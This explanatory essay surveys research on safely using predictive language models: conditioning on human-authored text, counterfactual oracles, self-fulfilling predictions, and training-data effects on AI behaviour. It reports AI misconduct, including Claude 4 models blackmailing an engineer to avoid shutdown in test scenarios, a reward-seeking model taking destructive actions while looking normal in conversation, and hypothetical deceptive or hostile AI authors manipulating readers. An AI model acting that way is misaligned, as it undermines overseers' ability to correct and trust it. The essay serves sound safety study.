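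Heitzig would build the set-valued oracle by training a network to predict what follows each hypothetical report and scoring it on what actually happens. A separate search would then find the set, and no training signal would pass back through that search. But each event shows only how people reacted to the report they received, so the network's estimates for other reports go untested. The Scientist AI predictor has the same problem when it estimates the effects of each possible announcement. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts change events and adding the results to the training data. Developers would then have to check whether what the predictor learned from these situations also holds for founders, drivers and governments.

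## Conditioning a predictive model on human work

Counterfactual oracles and the Scientist AI predictor both require developers to train a predictor in a new way. Hubinger and colleagues instead start from an ordinary pre-trained language model, assume it is a pure predictor, and ask how people could safely use it for difficult work. They propose having it predict the most useful things that capable humans might write. Their running example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. A user would give the model the opening of a text that good researchers could have written and let it continue.

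The more familiar approach is to have the model continue a conversation with an AI assistant. Hubinger and colleagues consider this highly unsafe, because the model has to predict what an AI would say, and that AI might be dangerous. If the model predicts a human instead, that human should answer yes when asked "Are you a person?", which would mislead the users of a commercial assistant. To avoid this, they suggest predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers.

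The proposal also differs from training a model to imitate particular people. An imitator has no clear reason to do better than the people it copies, but a predictor can estimate what people would write in circumstances that never occurred. A modest version would predict one researcher's work on days when they had slept well and were in a good mood. Hubinger and colleagues think a long run of somebody's best days could already be very helpful. The upper limit is what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in, say, five years.

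### What the camera records

Hubinger and colleagues take the idea of a camera from Paul Christiano and his co-authors, who imagined a predictor trained on footage from a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief is going to steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place, an accurate forecast of the footage will show the diamond. Anyone who used such forecasts to choose a security plan could pick one that only made the vault look safe.

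For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turned events into training data. People wrote text, some of it reached the internet, and software collected and filtered the pages and split them into tokens. Predicting this data well requires some model of both the world and this process. For example, private letters should be rare in the predicted text even if many people write them.

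In this picture, the model has hidden states, which represent features of the world that help explain the text, such as who wrote a document, when and why. Given a prompt, the model infers which hidden states would have made that text likely, then predicts what they would produce next. The inference can run backwards in time. If we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can conclude it was probably in the ground yesterday. Replying to a reader, Hubinger and colleagues said they mean this as a way of thinking about predictors and don't expect a network to carry out the inference literally.

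Different models can draw different inferences from the same observation. Suppose a text reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model with information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake.

Conditioning means giving the model observations, by prompt or by fine-tuning, and using its prediction of what would accompany them. A user can condition on a picture of a diamond in a vault but not on the diamond being there, because the model receives only the picture. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of conditioning an observation conditional. To get a prediction about a world in which some fact holds, the user has to find observations that would be very unlikely if the fact were false.

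### One request, step by step

Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They first gave it only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Its continuation began, "Unfortunately, there is no single solution", and went on to describe what a solution would involve. That is a reasonable forecast, since most articles with such a title would not contain a solution.

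They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. This time the model wrote an introduction saying that the report presented a full solution. Adding the institution's name had made the model more likely to write a document that at least claimed to solve the problem.

The third step is to add metadata, such as a document's date and web address. Developers would first have to train the model on documents labeled this way. A user could then specify that the report appeared at ARC's web address on an ordinary working day.

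Some invented numbers can illustrate what a predictor would infer at each step. Suppose that 90% of documents with the bare title are general articles, 8% are jokes or fiction, and 2% are serious research reports. Suppose also that ARC's name appears on 0.1% of the articles, 1% of the jokes and fiction, and 20% of the serious reports, and that among the documents with ARC's name, 90% of the serious reports and 2% of the others have the right address and date.

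| What the model has been given | General article | Joke or fiction | Serious report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Title and ARC's name | 16% | 14% | 70% |
| Title, name, address and date | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99.1% |

By the last step, the model is almost certainly predicting a serious report, but serious reports can be wrong. If only 1% of them contain a correct solution, the metadata does not change that figure. Observations that depend on correctness can raise it. For instance, if experts would endorse 80% of the correct reports and 5% of the flawed ones, adding an endorsement raises the probability of a correct solution to about 14%. Even then, the model cannot write a better solution than it is able to work out.

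The two GPT-3.5 samples are weak evidence that conditioning works this way. Each was a first attempt rather than the best of many, but the model had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. When Hubinger and colleagues tried ARC's name on an earlier model that had only been pre-trained, it didn't seem to help. They originally included an example with a future date, but removed it when further tests made them doubt that the effect was real.

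The metadata labels could also show what kind of document the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting the labels at random points in the training documents, each after a special marker. A user could then insert the marker into any text and see which address and date the model predicts. The researchers also want developers to commit publicly to labelling training documents honestly, because otherwise a model could treat a surprising date as probably false. A label is still only an observation, and somebody could fake it.

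People disagree about whether users can know which conditional a prompt produces. Hudson (2024), a co-author of the 2023 paper, wrote in *The Case for Predictive Models* that the paper's ideas had largely failed to gain traction and that most of its authors had moved on to other work, though Hudson remained confident in the ideas. A commenter replied that the safety advantage depends on understanding what the model is predicting, and that someone who just tries prompts until the outputs look good lacks that understanding and is more or less doing reinforcement learning by hand. The commenter also expected that choosing understandable conditionals would get less useful work out of a given model than ordinary fine-tuning, so developers would have to wait for larger and riskier models to get the same benefit.

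Hudson mostly agreed about the models of 2024 but expected developers to build the larger models anyway. On that view, the work is worth doing because the larger models will have these problems whatever people use them for. The criticism still applies to conditioning as a research method, since the table above relies on probabilities that nobody can determine with confidence for a real model.

### The present or the future

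A user could ask a predictive model for Alignment Forum posts from 2050. If the model predicted a plausible course of events up to that date, the user could read decades of research early. But a model that has only seen documents from the past may never predict a future one. It may instead predict a document that someone writes today and dates 2050.

Hubinger and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that GPT-3.5 probably did the latter. When it wrote texts that were supposed to come from the future, they tended to use "today" to mean the real present. When they asked a related model whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date. The model was inconsistent, and could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, such as when it accepted a report of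 snow in New York in July.

They suggest two ways to get real predictions about the future. Developers could train the model on documents in chronological order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. But closely spaced documents only teach prediction over short intervals, while widely spaced ones provide few examples. Alternatively, developers could label the training documents with their dates, and users could then ask for text from a future date.

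Predicting the future is dangerous mainly because the future may contain powerful AI systems, whose writing the model might then predict. Predicting a counterfactual present, meaning a version of today's world in which the observation holds, keeps the date fixed but has two drawbacks. The model can only show abilities that somebody might plausibly have today, even if it is capable of more. And an observation that is very unlikely today would need an unusual explanation. If a complete solution to alignment appeared today, the most likely explanation might be something much stranger than rapid progress by researchers at ARC.

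Instead of the strange explanation, the model might infer a world in which alignment research has been going better for years, which would limit how odd its predictions became. Developers could also remove training documents that make the observation implausible, although the model might then learn to predict the effects of the filtering. Hubinger and colleagues favour neither the present nor the future overall.

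Both options assume that a model can predict a world that differs from the one in its training data, which Hudson acknowledges may take extra training. Hubinger and colleagues propose an experiment that gives a model a page from a physics textbook, altered so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with correct seven-dimensional physics, with the original textbook or with science fiction, and only the first is the kind of prediction that conditioning requires.

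### When the model takes the observation for something else

Hubinger and colleagues describe five further difficulties as minor, because they don't expect any of them to lead to a catastrophe. In each, the model finds an explanation for the prompt that the user didn't intend.

The simplest problem is that the model may predict fiction. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a real book or an April Fools' joke. To address this, the user could add observations that a joke would be unlikely to produce, such as that the book was still online several days later, that it didn't appear on 1 April, that independent experts published detailed analyses of it, and that well-known researchers endorsed it with cryptographic signatures.

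A model may also identify the prompt as a prompt. Suppose a particular text has a one in a million chance of being published on a real website, and a one in ten thousand chance of being written as a prompt that later ended up in training data. The second explanation is then about 99% likely, and the best prediction may be more of the prompt instead of the research the user wanted.

Making prompts look like real documents helps only up to a point, because some details are easier to check than to produce. For example, a real document from the future might include the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A reader could check the factors by multiplying them, but a user today cannot supply them. The user would have trouble identifying every such detail to leave out, and a conspicuous gap might reveal the forgery. Hubinger and colleagues therefore put more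 hope in a model that can recognise a prompt and still predict what would follow if the text had really appeared. Whether training produces such a model depends on what is easy for networks to learn, which they say is very uncertain. Removing collections of prompts from the training data would also help.

The third difficulty arises when a model writes a long text, because everything it has written so far becomes part of its prompt. If it can tell its own writing from other people's, the most likely continuation is whatever it would say next, so any prediction it makes is correct, as in the earlier case of f(p) = p. Hubinger and colleagues expect that recognising machine-written text will generally be easier than generating text that can't be recognised as machine-written. The model could avoid the problem by treating the text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it, but again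 training may or may not instil this habit. They expect developers to work on this problem and the previous one for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends prompts or predicts itself is not much use.

Observations given to the model can also contradict each other or the laws of nature. If a video contains subtle physical errors, the model may infer that it is an animated film. A second AI could produce more consistent observations, but the first model might detect that an AI made them and start predicting AI output. Hubinger and colleagues suggest leaving out the details. For example, the user could condition the model on a statement that an image classifier found a dog in a picture, without supplying the picture, and let the model fill in the rest.

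Finally, the people in the predicted text may work out that they are in a prediction. Suppose a company makes its decisions by having a model continue an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that the interviewer keeps asking him to run somebody else's company, conclude that he is in a simulation, and answer accordingly. A model might avoid this by never letting its characters notice anything odd, but that could make its predictions less accurate. Users can reduce the problem by describing situations that could plausibly occur. This is harder when reinforcement learning determines what the model conditions on, because developers may then create an implausible situation unintentionally.

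### When the prediction includes its own readers

A model that predicts the future also has to predict the behaviour of people who read predictions, including its own. Pre-training doesn't determine how the model will deal with this. Its outputs never affected the training documents, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for taking the effects of its predictions into account.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a model might handle the problem. It might use a rough approximation, for instance by modeling only a few levels of predictors predicting predictors. That needn't be dangerous, although nobody knows what starting assumptions the model would use. Or it might look for a fixed point and, if there are several, prefer the one that makes the outcome most certain. They note that this preference is unsafe because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

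People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if its forecast results looked terrible. This favours forecasts of futures that look good to readers, who may misjudge a complicated future. Some forecasts can also come true even though everybody dislikes them. A shareholder who reads that a share price will fall does better by selling, although shareholders as a group would be better off if nobody sold.

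One possible solution is to condition on a world in which nobody sees the model's predictions. But people seldom ignore a powerful tool, so the model may give weight to sinister explanations for why they do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people could commit in advance to letting a random device determine whether they look, as with a counterfactual oracle. The user would then condition on the outcome in which they don't look. But the user can only give the model a report of that outcome, and the model may assign some probability to tampering. Other AI systems in the predicted world might also work out what the model would have predicted and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI systems at all.

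Another option is to ask only about the past, which no forecast can change. A user could restrict questions to the period between the model's last training document and the end of its development. That period is too short for most long research projects. The user could also describe a different version of an earlier period, but the model may revert to the events recorded in its training data.

A prediction about the past can still be connected to its outcome. A model might treat its own existence as evidence and skew every story towards a world in which its developers build it. It might also infer that similar models make similar predictions. Its own answer would then be evidence of the answer a related model had given people in the past, and it could choose one that would have been self-fulfilling for both.

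Ideally, the predictor would never consider the effects of its predictions, a property that Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness. They say this property is hard even to define, because a prediction can affect events through its readers, other AI systems and the questions people ask next.

### Why the camera has to be fixed

Whether a model's own answer can affect what it is predicting depends partly on what the model has learned to treat as its camera. Hubinger and colleagues want a predictor with a fixed, physical camera, such as whatever appears on a certain set of websites from 2015 to 2022. A language model might instead be what they call a general inductor, which considers any process that could have produced its data.

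Their main reason for this requirement is a problem they call anthropic capture. As in Vanessa Kosoy's objection to Bayesian predictors, a general inductor would give some probability to its data coming from a simulation, whose operator could manipulate its forecasts. Extra observations helped with fiction, but they don't help here because a simulation can reproduce any observation. Improbable observations can make a simulation more likely. Suppose the model gives a one in a million chance to a simulation that would show exactly what the user described. If the real world would show it only once in a hundred million cases, the simulation becomes about 99% likely. A model whose camera is a particular set of real websites would not predict simulated websites, because those are a different camera.

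A fixed camera with an end date would also stop a model from predicting the effects of its own answer. Suppose somebody asks in 2026 how likely a bank is to fail. If the model's camera stopped recording in 2022, the model predicts how a page from 2015 to 2022 would continue after the question. No answer given in 2026 can change such a page, so the reaction function is flat, as in pre-training. A general inductor might instead treat the text on the user's screen as its data, and its answer can influence the future of that text.

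Much of the protection comes from the end date. If the camera is whatever those websites will ever show, it is still physical, but the model's answer about the bank can affect next month's news pages, which are part of what the model has to predict. The protection therefore conflicts with using the model to predict the future. It also requires the model to infer its own date correctly. If the model placed itself in 2021, it might treat the pages of 2022 as something its answer could still change.

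Checking which camera a model has learned is difficult because both kinds fit the training data. Every training document came from the developers' collection process, so a general inductor that gives nearly all its weight to that process would predict the documents as well as a model with a fixed camera. The two might differ only on a very unusual prompt, or when the model has evidence that it is no longer in training.

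Hubinger and colleagues suggest looking for differences by telling a model something improbable about its camera and seeing how its predictions change. For example, researchers could tell it that somebody has destroyed the internet or corrupted the data collection. A suitable reaction would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how the model would react to other improbable observations. Hubinger and colleagues think researchers will probably need tools for inspecting the network directly to be confident, and they list how to recognise a physical camera with such tools as an open problem.

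Hubinger and colleagues' argument that prediction is a simple objective is also weaker for this kind of predictor. A general inductor may be the simplest version, because it doesn't have to store which websites count or when the recording stopped. A deceptive agent doesn't have to store these details either, since it could work out what its developers were collecting when it needed to. A network might ignore simulations because considering them doesn't improve its training score, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a very general search for explanations would include them anyway.

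Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting the training data as simply as possible to make the right camera easier to learn. Developers could also train a separate, smaller model to turn information about the world into the text that the camera would record, so that the main predictor has less to learn about the camera. The smaller model could also turn out to be a general inductor, but they think that a strong preference for fast computation during its training might prevent this.

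## When a conditioned model predicts another AI

Conditioning on human work helps only if the model predicts that a human is doing it. If the prompt makes an AI author more likely, an accurate predictor will continue the text as that AI would. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this danger at greater length than any other.

One sample suggests how easily a model could end up predicting another AI's writing. A version of GPT-3.5 was given only the heading "The future of AI". It wrote a bland article about jobs and the misuse of technology, then ended with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." When asked for the author right after the heading, it answered "Sophia". By the end of the article, the model may have detected signs that its own prose was machine-written, or it may have learned that only AI-written articles credit their author so late. Its fine-tuning could also have taught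 it to present itself as an AI, so the sample is weak evidence.

The problem grows as AI systems improve, because the quality of work becomes evidence of whether a human or an AI produced it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, such a game was most likely played by outstanding humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game was most likely played by a chess program. A predictor that continues the record of such a game should therefore predict a program's moves.

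### How good work points to an AI author

Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that an AI wrote any given research report. A user then adds observations that would fit only an outstanding report, and AI authors write such reports 200 times as often as human authors do. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this likelihood ratio:

(0.01 / 0.99) × 200 ≈ 2.02

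Odds of about two to one mean a probability of about 67%, and counting gives the same answer. Among a million reports, AIs wrote 10,000 and people wrote 990,000. If one AI report in 50 is outstanding, there are 200 outstanding AI reports. If one human report in 10,000 is outstanding, there are 99 outstanding human ones.

| Starting probability of an AI author | AI authors 10 times as likely to write it | AI authors 200 times as likely to write it |
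|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% | 96% |

Some ways of getting better work from a model therefore also make it more likely to predict an AI author. For example, adding expert endorsements to a prompt raises the chance that the predicted report is correct. But if AI authors are correct more often than human ones, the endorsements also raise the chance that the author is an AI.

The starting probability has probably risen a lot since 2023. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training data. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text, compared with almost none before 2022. Since early 2025 the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year. The share was 27.5% on the least-connected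 websites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the best-connected ones.

With a starting probability of 24%, a likelihood ratio of 10 would make an AI author 76% likely. But the 24% is a share of pages, including those that a person wrote and an AI only edited. Developers also choose which pages to train on, so the share of AI-written text in a particular model's training data could be much lower or higher. A date label on the document would also matter, since a report from 2015 is very unlikely to have an AI author.

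### A hostile author and a predictor with no aim

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a catastrophe could begin when someone asks a predictive model for a text that people are very unlikely to write, such as a full solution to the alignment problem that appears within a year. Because human authorship is so improbable, the model has to weigh it against other improbable explanations, including that an AI wrote the text. That AI might be trustworthy, but it might also be hostile and have published a false solution to manipulate its readers. A future AI could try to influence people today by publishing work that would mislead them if a predictor showed it to them early.

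In this scenario, the aim belongs to the author that the predictor depicts, and the predictor itself only predicts accurately. Someone could remove that author by changing the prompt, but this would not remove a mesa-optimizer's standing objective. The predictor also doesn't have to steer events towards outcomes that are easy to forecast. A hostile author gains influence because the user has asked for something remarkable, whereas the agents that Vanessa Kosoy imagined among a predictor's hypotheses gain it by forecasting well.

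The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. It would be foolish to trust that researcher, and Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of such researchers could threaten humanity's survival. A model with human-level ability could include only deceptions it was able to devise, so experts might catch some of them, but readers would think they were reading the work of an honest colleague.

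The training data doesn't have to contain anything by a hostile AI either, because the model only has to give some probability to such an AI existing, and a lot of human writing discusses that possibility. That probability rises whenever a user asks for something people are unlikely to produce. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect predictors to start imitating hostile superintelligences before any exist.

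Hubinger and colleagues conclude that "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". If hostile AIs are unlikely to appear, a good predictor gives them little weight and its research reports are probably honest. If they are likely to appear, the predictor will often depict them. Conditioning would then work only where it was needed least, and would not reduce the overall risk. Hubinger and colleagues say this follows if nobody finds a remedy, and they discuss eight possible ones.

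### Describing a world with fewer dangerous AIs

One remedy is to describe a world where nobody could have built a powerful AI. The user might condition the model on news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, or that an international crisis has cut off the factories' supplies. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work for a long time.

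But the user can only supply reports of these events, and a hostile AI that already existed could fake the reports. In the following invented example, a user asks for a solution to alignment, then adds news of a chip disaster that the model had given a 1% probability.

| How the text could come about | Without the disaster | With the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| People find a solution | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
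| A hostile AI built later fakes one | 1 in 1,000 | Impossible |
| A hostile AI that already exists fakes one | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Resulting probability of a hostile author | 91% | 91% |

The disaster rules out future AIs, but it also makes the honest explanation a hundred times less likely, so the existing AI replaces them as the suspected hostile author. If the model had considered the disaster 50% likely, the probability of a hostile author would have fallen to 17%. Users therefore need conditions that greatly slow AI development without being very improbable.

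The outcome depends on the model's own probabilities, which users may misjudge. A model that represents international politics more accurately than its users do might assign a far lower probability to nuclear war, and so treat reports of one as a sign of manipulation. Users could ask the model for its probabilities first, but Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for alternative versions of the present than for future events.

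Users could also limit their requests to the next few months, which gives other people less time to build a dangerous AI. But human researchers would also have less time to produce the work, which makes a human author less plausible.

Asking a model to predict text from the past would make it less likely that a hostile AI already exists in the world being predicted. Developers could train the model only on older text, which Visokay and colleagues' estimates suggest would be almost free of AI writing, but its training data would then contain nothing about later events or research. If developers included recent text and asked about a different past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, the training data would show that no such war happened. The model might infer that the text is fiction or that a superintelligence has falsified the record.

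A user could instead accept that AIs will write the best work and try to get the model to predict friendly ones. For instance, the prompt could include reports that all the leading companies had adopted a safer way of building AI, with better testing and more cooperation than in reality. The user would need to know which method is safer. If the model assigned no probability to the reported method working, reports of its success would raise the probability it assigned to mistakes or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach useful mainly as a backstop, for cases where the model predicts an AI despite the user's precautions.

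### Checking, dividing and filtering the work

If the model might still predict text by a hostile AI, people could accept only answers that a computer can verify, such as formal mathematical proofs. But nobody knows how to verify most of the work that people want from a powerful AI, and a verifier may have flaws that a clever AI could exploit. Hubinger and colleagues expect this approach to fail, so they look for ways to avoid predicting a hostile superintelligence. For planning, they assume that reading its predicted words would always be fatal. This is cautious, since a weak model's attempt to predict those words might do no harm.

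People could also start with a smaller request by asking the model how to condition it safely. It is more believable that humans made progress on that question than that they completely solved alignment. However, the predicted researchers might conclude that there is no safe way, and by then a careful company would have used up its lead over competitors building the model.

Dividing a large problem among many short predictions would let each one stay close to the present, where it is less likely to come from a hostile AI. But the total risk grows with the number of predictions. If each has an independent one in a thousand chance of coming from a hostile AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a thousand predictions does. The total risk doesn't grow this way if the model's predictions already reflect whether hostile AIs are common and only the users are unsure, because then the predictions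 are either all safe or all unsafe.

Users also can't safely feed one prediction into the next to get a longer stretch of research. A year's work is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and each further step makes it less believable that humans did the work.

Developers could instead remove AI writing from the training data, so that the model learns that its data never includes any. But even a little AI text that escaped the filter would teach the model otherwise, and Visokay and colleagues' work suggests that a lot would escape. One detector they tested caught only about 15% of the AI text in languages other than English, and they had to correct for errors in every detector they used. Even with a perfect filter, a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. The Scientist AI design instead stores texts as claims that somebody made, which separates what a hostile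 author would say from what is true.

### How much ability conditioning can safely draw out

The last remedy is to limit what users request. In its strictest form, they would never request anything better than people are likely to write. Hubinger and colleagues hope their other techniques could raise this limit from the work of an ordinary person to the best work that any conceivable group of humans could do. They consider conditioning unsafe beyond that point, because only an AI could have written such text.

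The limit doesn't depend on the model's ability. A model that can barely do competent work becomes dangerous at the same kind of request as one that could outperform every human. But with the weaker model, an extravagant request adds risk without benefit, because the model can't write the better text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a list of increasingly ambitious prompts, measuring how good the answers are, and stopping once they no longer improve.

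Decision transformers learn to predict the score a text will get before they write it, so a user can request a particular score. This would give users finer control over how much they ask for, but it also makes it easy to request a score far higher than any in the training data, which the technique should prevent.

Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that conditioning will work for AI systems at every level of ability. It can reduce the risk from AI only if models that match the best possible human work can produce something important, such as a better method for controlling stronger systems, that models working at an ordinary human level can't.

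### When the prompt says that the author is an AI

Commercial developers usually tell the model that it is an AI assistant instead of trying to make it predict humans, so the model doesn't have to infer whether the author is an AI. Its behavior then depends on what kind of AI it predicts, and much of that prediction may be based on science fiction and on articles warning that AIs will turn on people.

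In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued that a model trained to predict a blog post about powerful AIs having bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. He called for small experiments first, then large ones at AI companies if the effect was real. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical".

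Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test that changed the pre-training data itself. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the data. For two others, they added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations to the ordinary data, making up about 1% of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

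The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios. Each offered two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around one set of scenarios and held back a second set to see whether any effect carried over to it. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

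| Pre-training data | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-back scenarios. The effect of the bad examples was small and didn't carry over. Each question had two options, so random answers would have scored 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the model had learned bad behaviour or only that its answers had become less consistent. Filtering was less effective than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered model had hardly ever read about an AI facing such a choice, whereas the good examples often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting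 it.

The effect persisted after instruction tuning and training on people's preferences between answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pre-trained on ordinary text. But the model that had seen bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, which the simple version of the hypothesis doesn't predict. Tice and colleagues tested small models on short questions and didn't use reinforcement learning on task outcomes.

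Anthropic has reported a similar effect in much larger models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that this happened mostly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, with no situations where the model acts by using software tools. They think that in those situations the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in such a story would. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

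They then trained models on invented stories in which an AI follows the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger collection, which added documents about the principles themselves, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The results fit the idea that a model fills gaps in its training with predictions about how AIs behave. They could also mean that reading about good conduct improves conduct in some more general way, but that wouldn't explain the effect of the name.

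### How easily later training overrides those expectations

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that these gains can be fragile. They studied midtraining, an extra stage in which a base model, before learning to hold conversations, reads documents describing how it should behave. In their main experiment, the model chose which ship to send on a trading run. One version had read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another had read about dispatchers who maximize profit.

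Next, they fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

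This reversal is consistent with the model still being a predictor. The ambiguous examples contain no evidence of the dispatcher's motive, so all the evidence about motive in the fine-tuning data comes from the 164 clear ones, and a good predictor should give them a lot of weight. For developers, this means that a few carelessly chosen examples can undo the effect of a large amount of well-chosen training text. Baines and colleagues used models with up to 110 billion parameters, and note that AI companies' methods may differ from theirs.

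### Whether a trained assistant is still a predictor

Choosing a safe author for the model to predict only works if the model is still a predictor after training. Under the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the model remains a predictor and reinforcement learning only changes which text it predicts, so developers could pick a safe author by picking the right reward. But if training has produced an agent that pursues its own objective, changing the prompt does not offer the same protection.

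Hubinger and colleagues expect fine-tuning on ordinary documents to leave a predictor intact, because it closely resembles pre-training. It is less clear that reinforcement learning would, because it trains the model on its own outputs, selected for their reward, and no real process of collecting text would produce such data. Reinforcement learning also gives the model more AI writing to learn from.

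There is a mathematical argument for the hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues cite a result by Korbak and colleagues about reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving away from its pre-trained version. Such training maximizes

average reward − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the pre-trained model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model gives each output x the probability

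P_new(x) = P_old(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the pre-trained model gives 10% to a reply with a reward of 1 and 90% to a reply with a reward of 0. If β is 1, the first reply's probability rises to 23%. If β is 0.2, it rises to 94%, and without any penalty it would reach 100%.

If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the output has some property, such as being accurate, the formula becomes Bayes' rule. The trained model is then exactly the pre-trained model conditioned on that property. Developers often stop training early instead of using an explicit penalty. Hubinger and colleagues think this may have a similar effect in practice, though the proof doesn't cover it.

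Models trained with reinforcement learning also visibly depart from exact conditioning. They often settle on one kind of reply, which is called mode collapse. Pre-training penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything that people write, so its outputs vary widely. Reinforcement learning penalizes it for writing things that people dislike, but hardly at all for leaving out things they would have liked. Hubinger and colleagues take mode collapse as a hint that there may be other, more worrying differences.

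Even a perfect predictor could learn the wrong condition. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. A prompt supplies the condition directly, but a model trained by reinforcement learning has to store it in its weights. Storing a description of the right kind of helpful assistant might take up more of the network than storing a simple goal from which the model could work out what its trainers want to see. If training favours the more compact network, it might then produce a deceptive agent.

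Baines and colleagues' reinforcement learning results fit the hypothesis less well than their other results. They rewarded a 26-billion-parameter model for choosing the right ship in cases where the charter and the profit motive agreed. Because both motives earned the same reward, exact conditioning should not have changed the balance that midtraining had set between them. With ordinary fine-tuning on these cases, midtraining raised the rate of following the charter by 34% compared with a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and both models came to prefer profit.

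When the model did reason in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the profitable ship anyway. The researchers had transferred the effects of midtraining from a base model to one that had already been post-trained, which may have influenced the result. The lasting improvement that Kutasov and colleagues reported may depend on what the later training rewards, since their later training was partly for good behaviour.

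Conversations with a model may not reveal which kind of system it has become. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions to get it, but was indistinguishable from an ordinary model in conversational tests.
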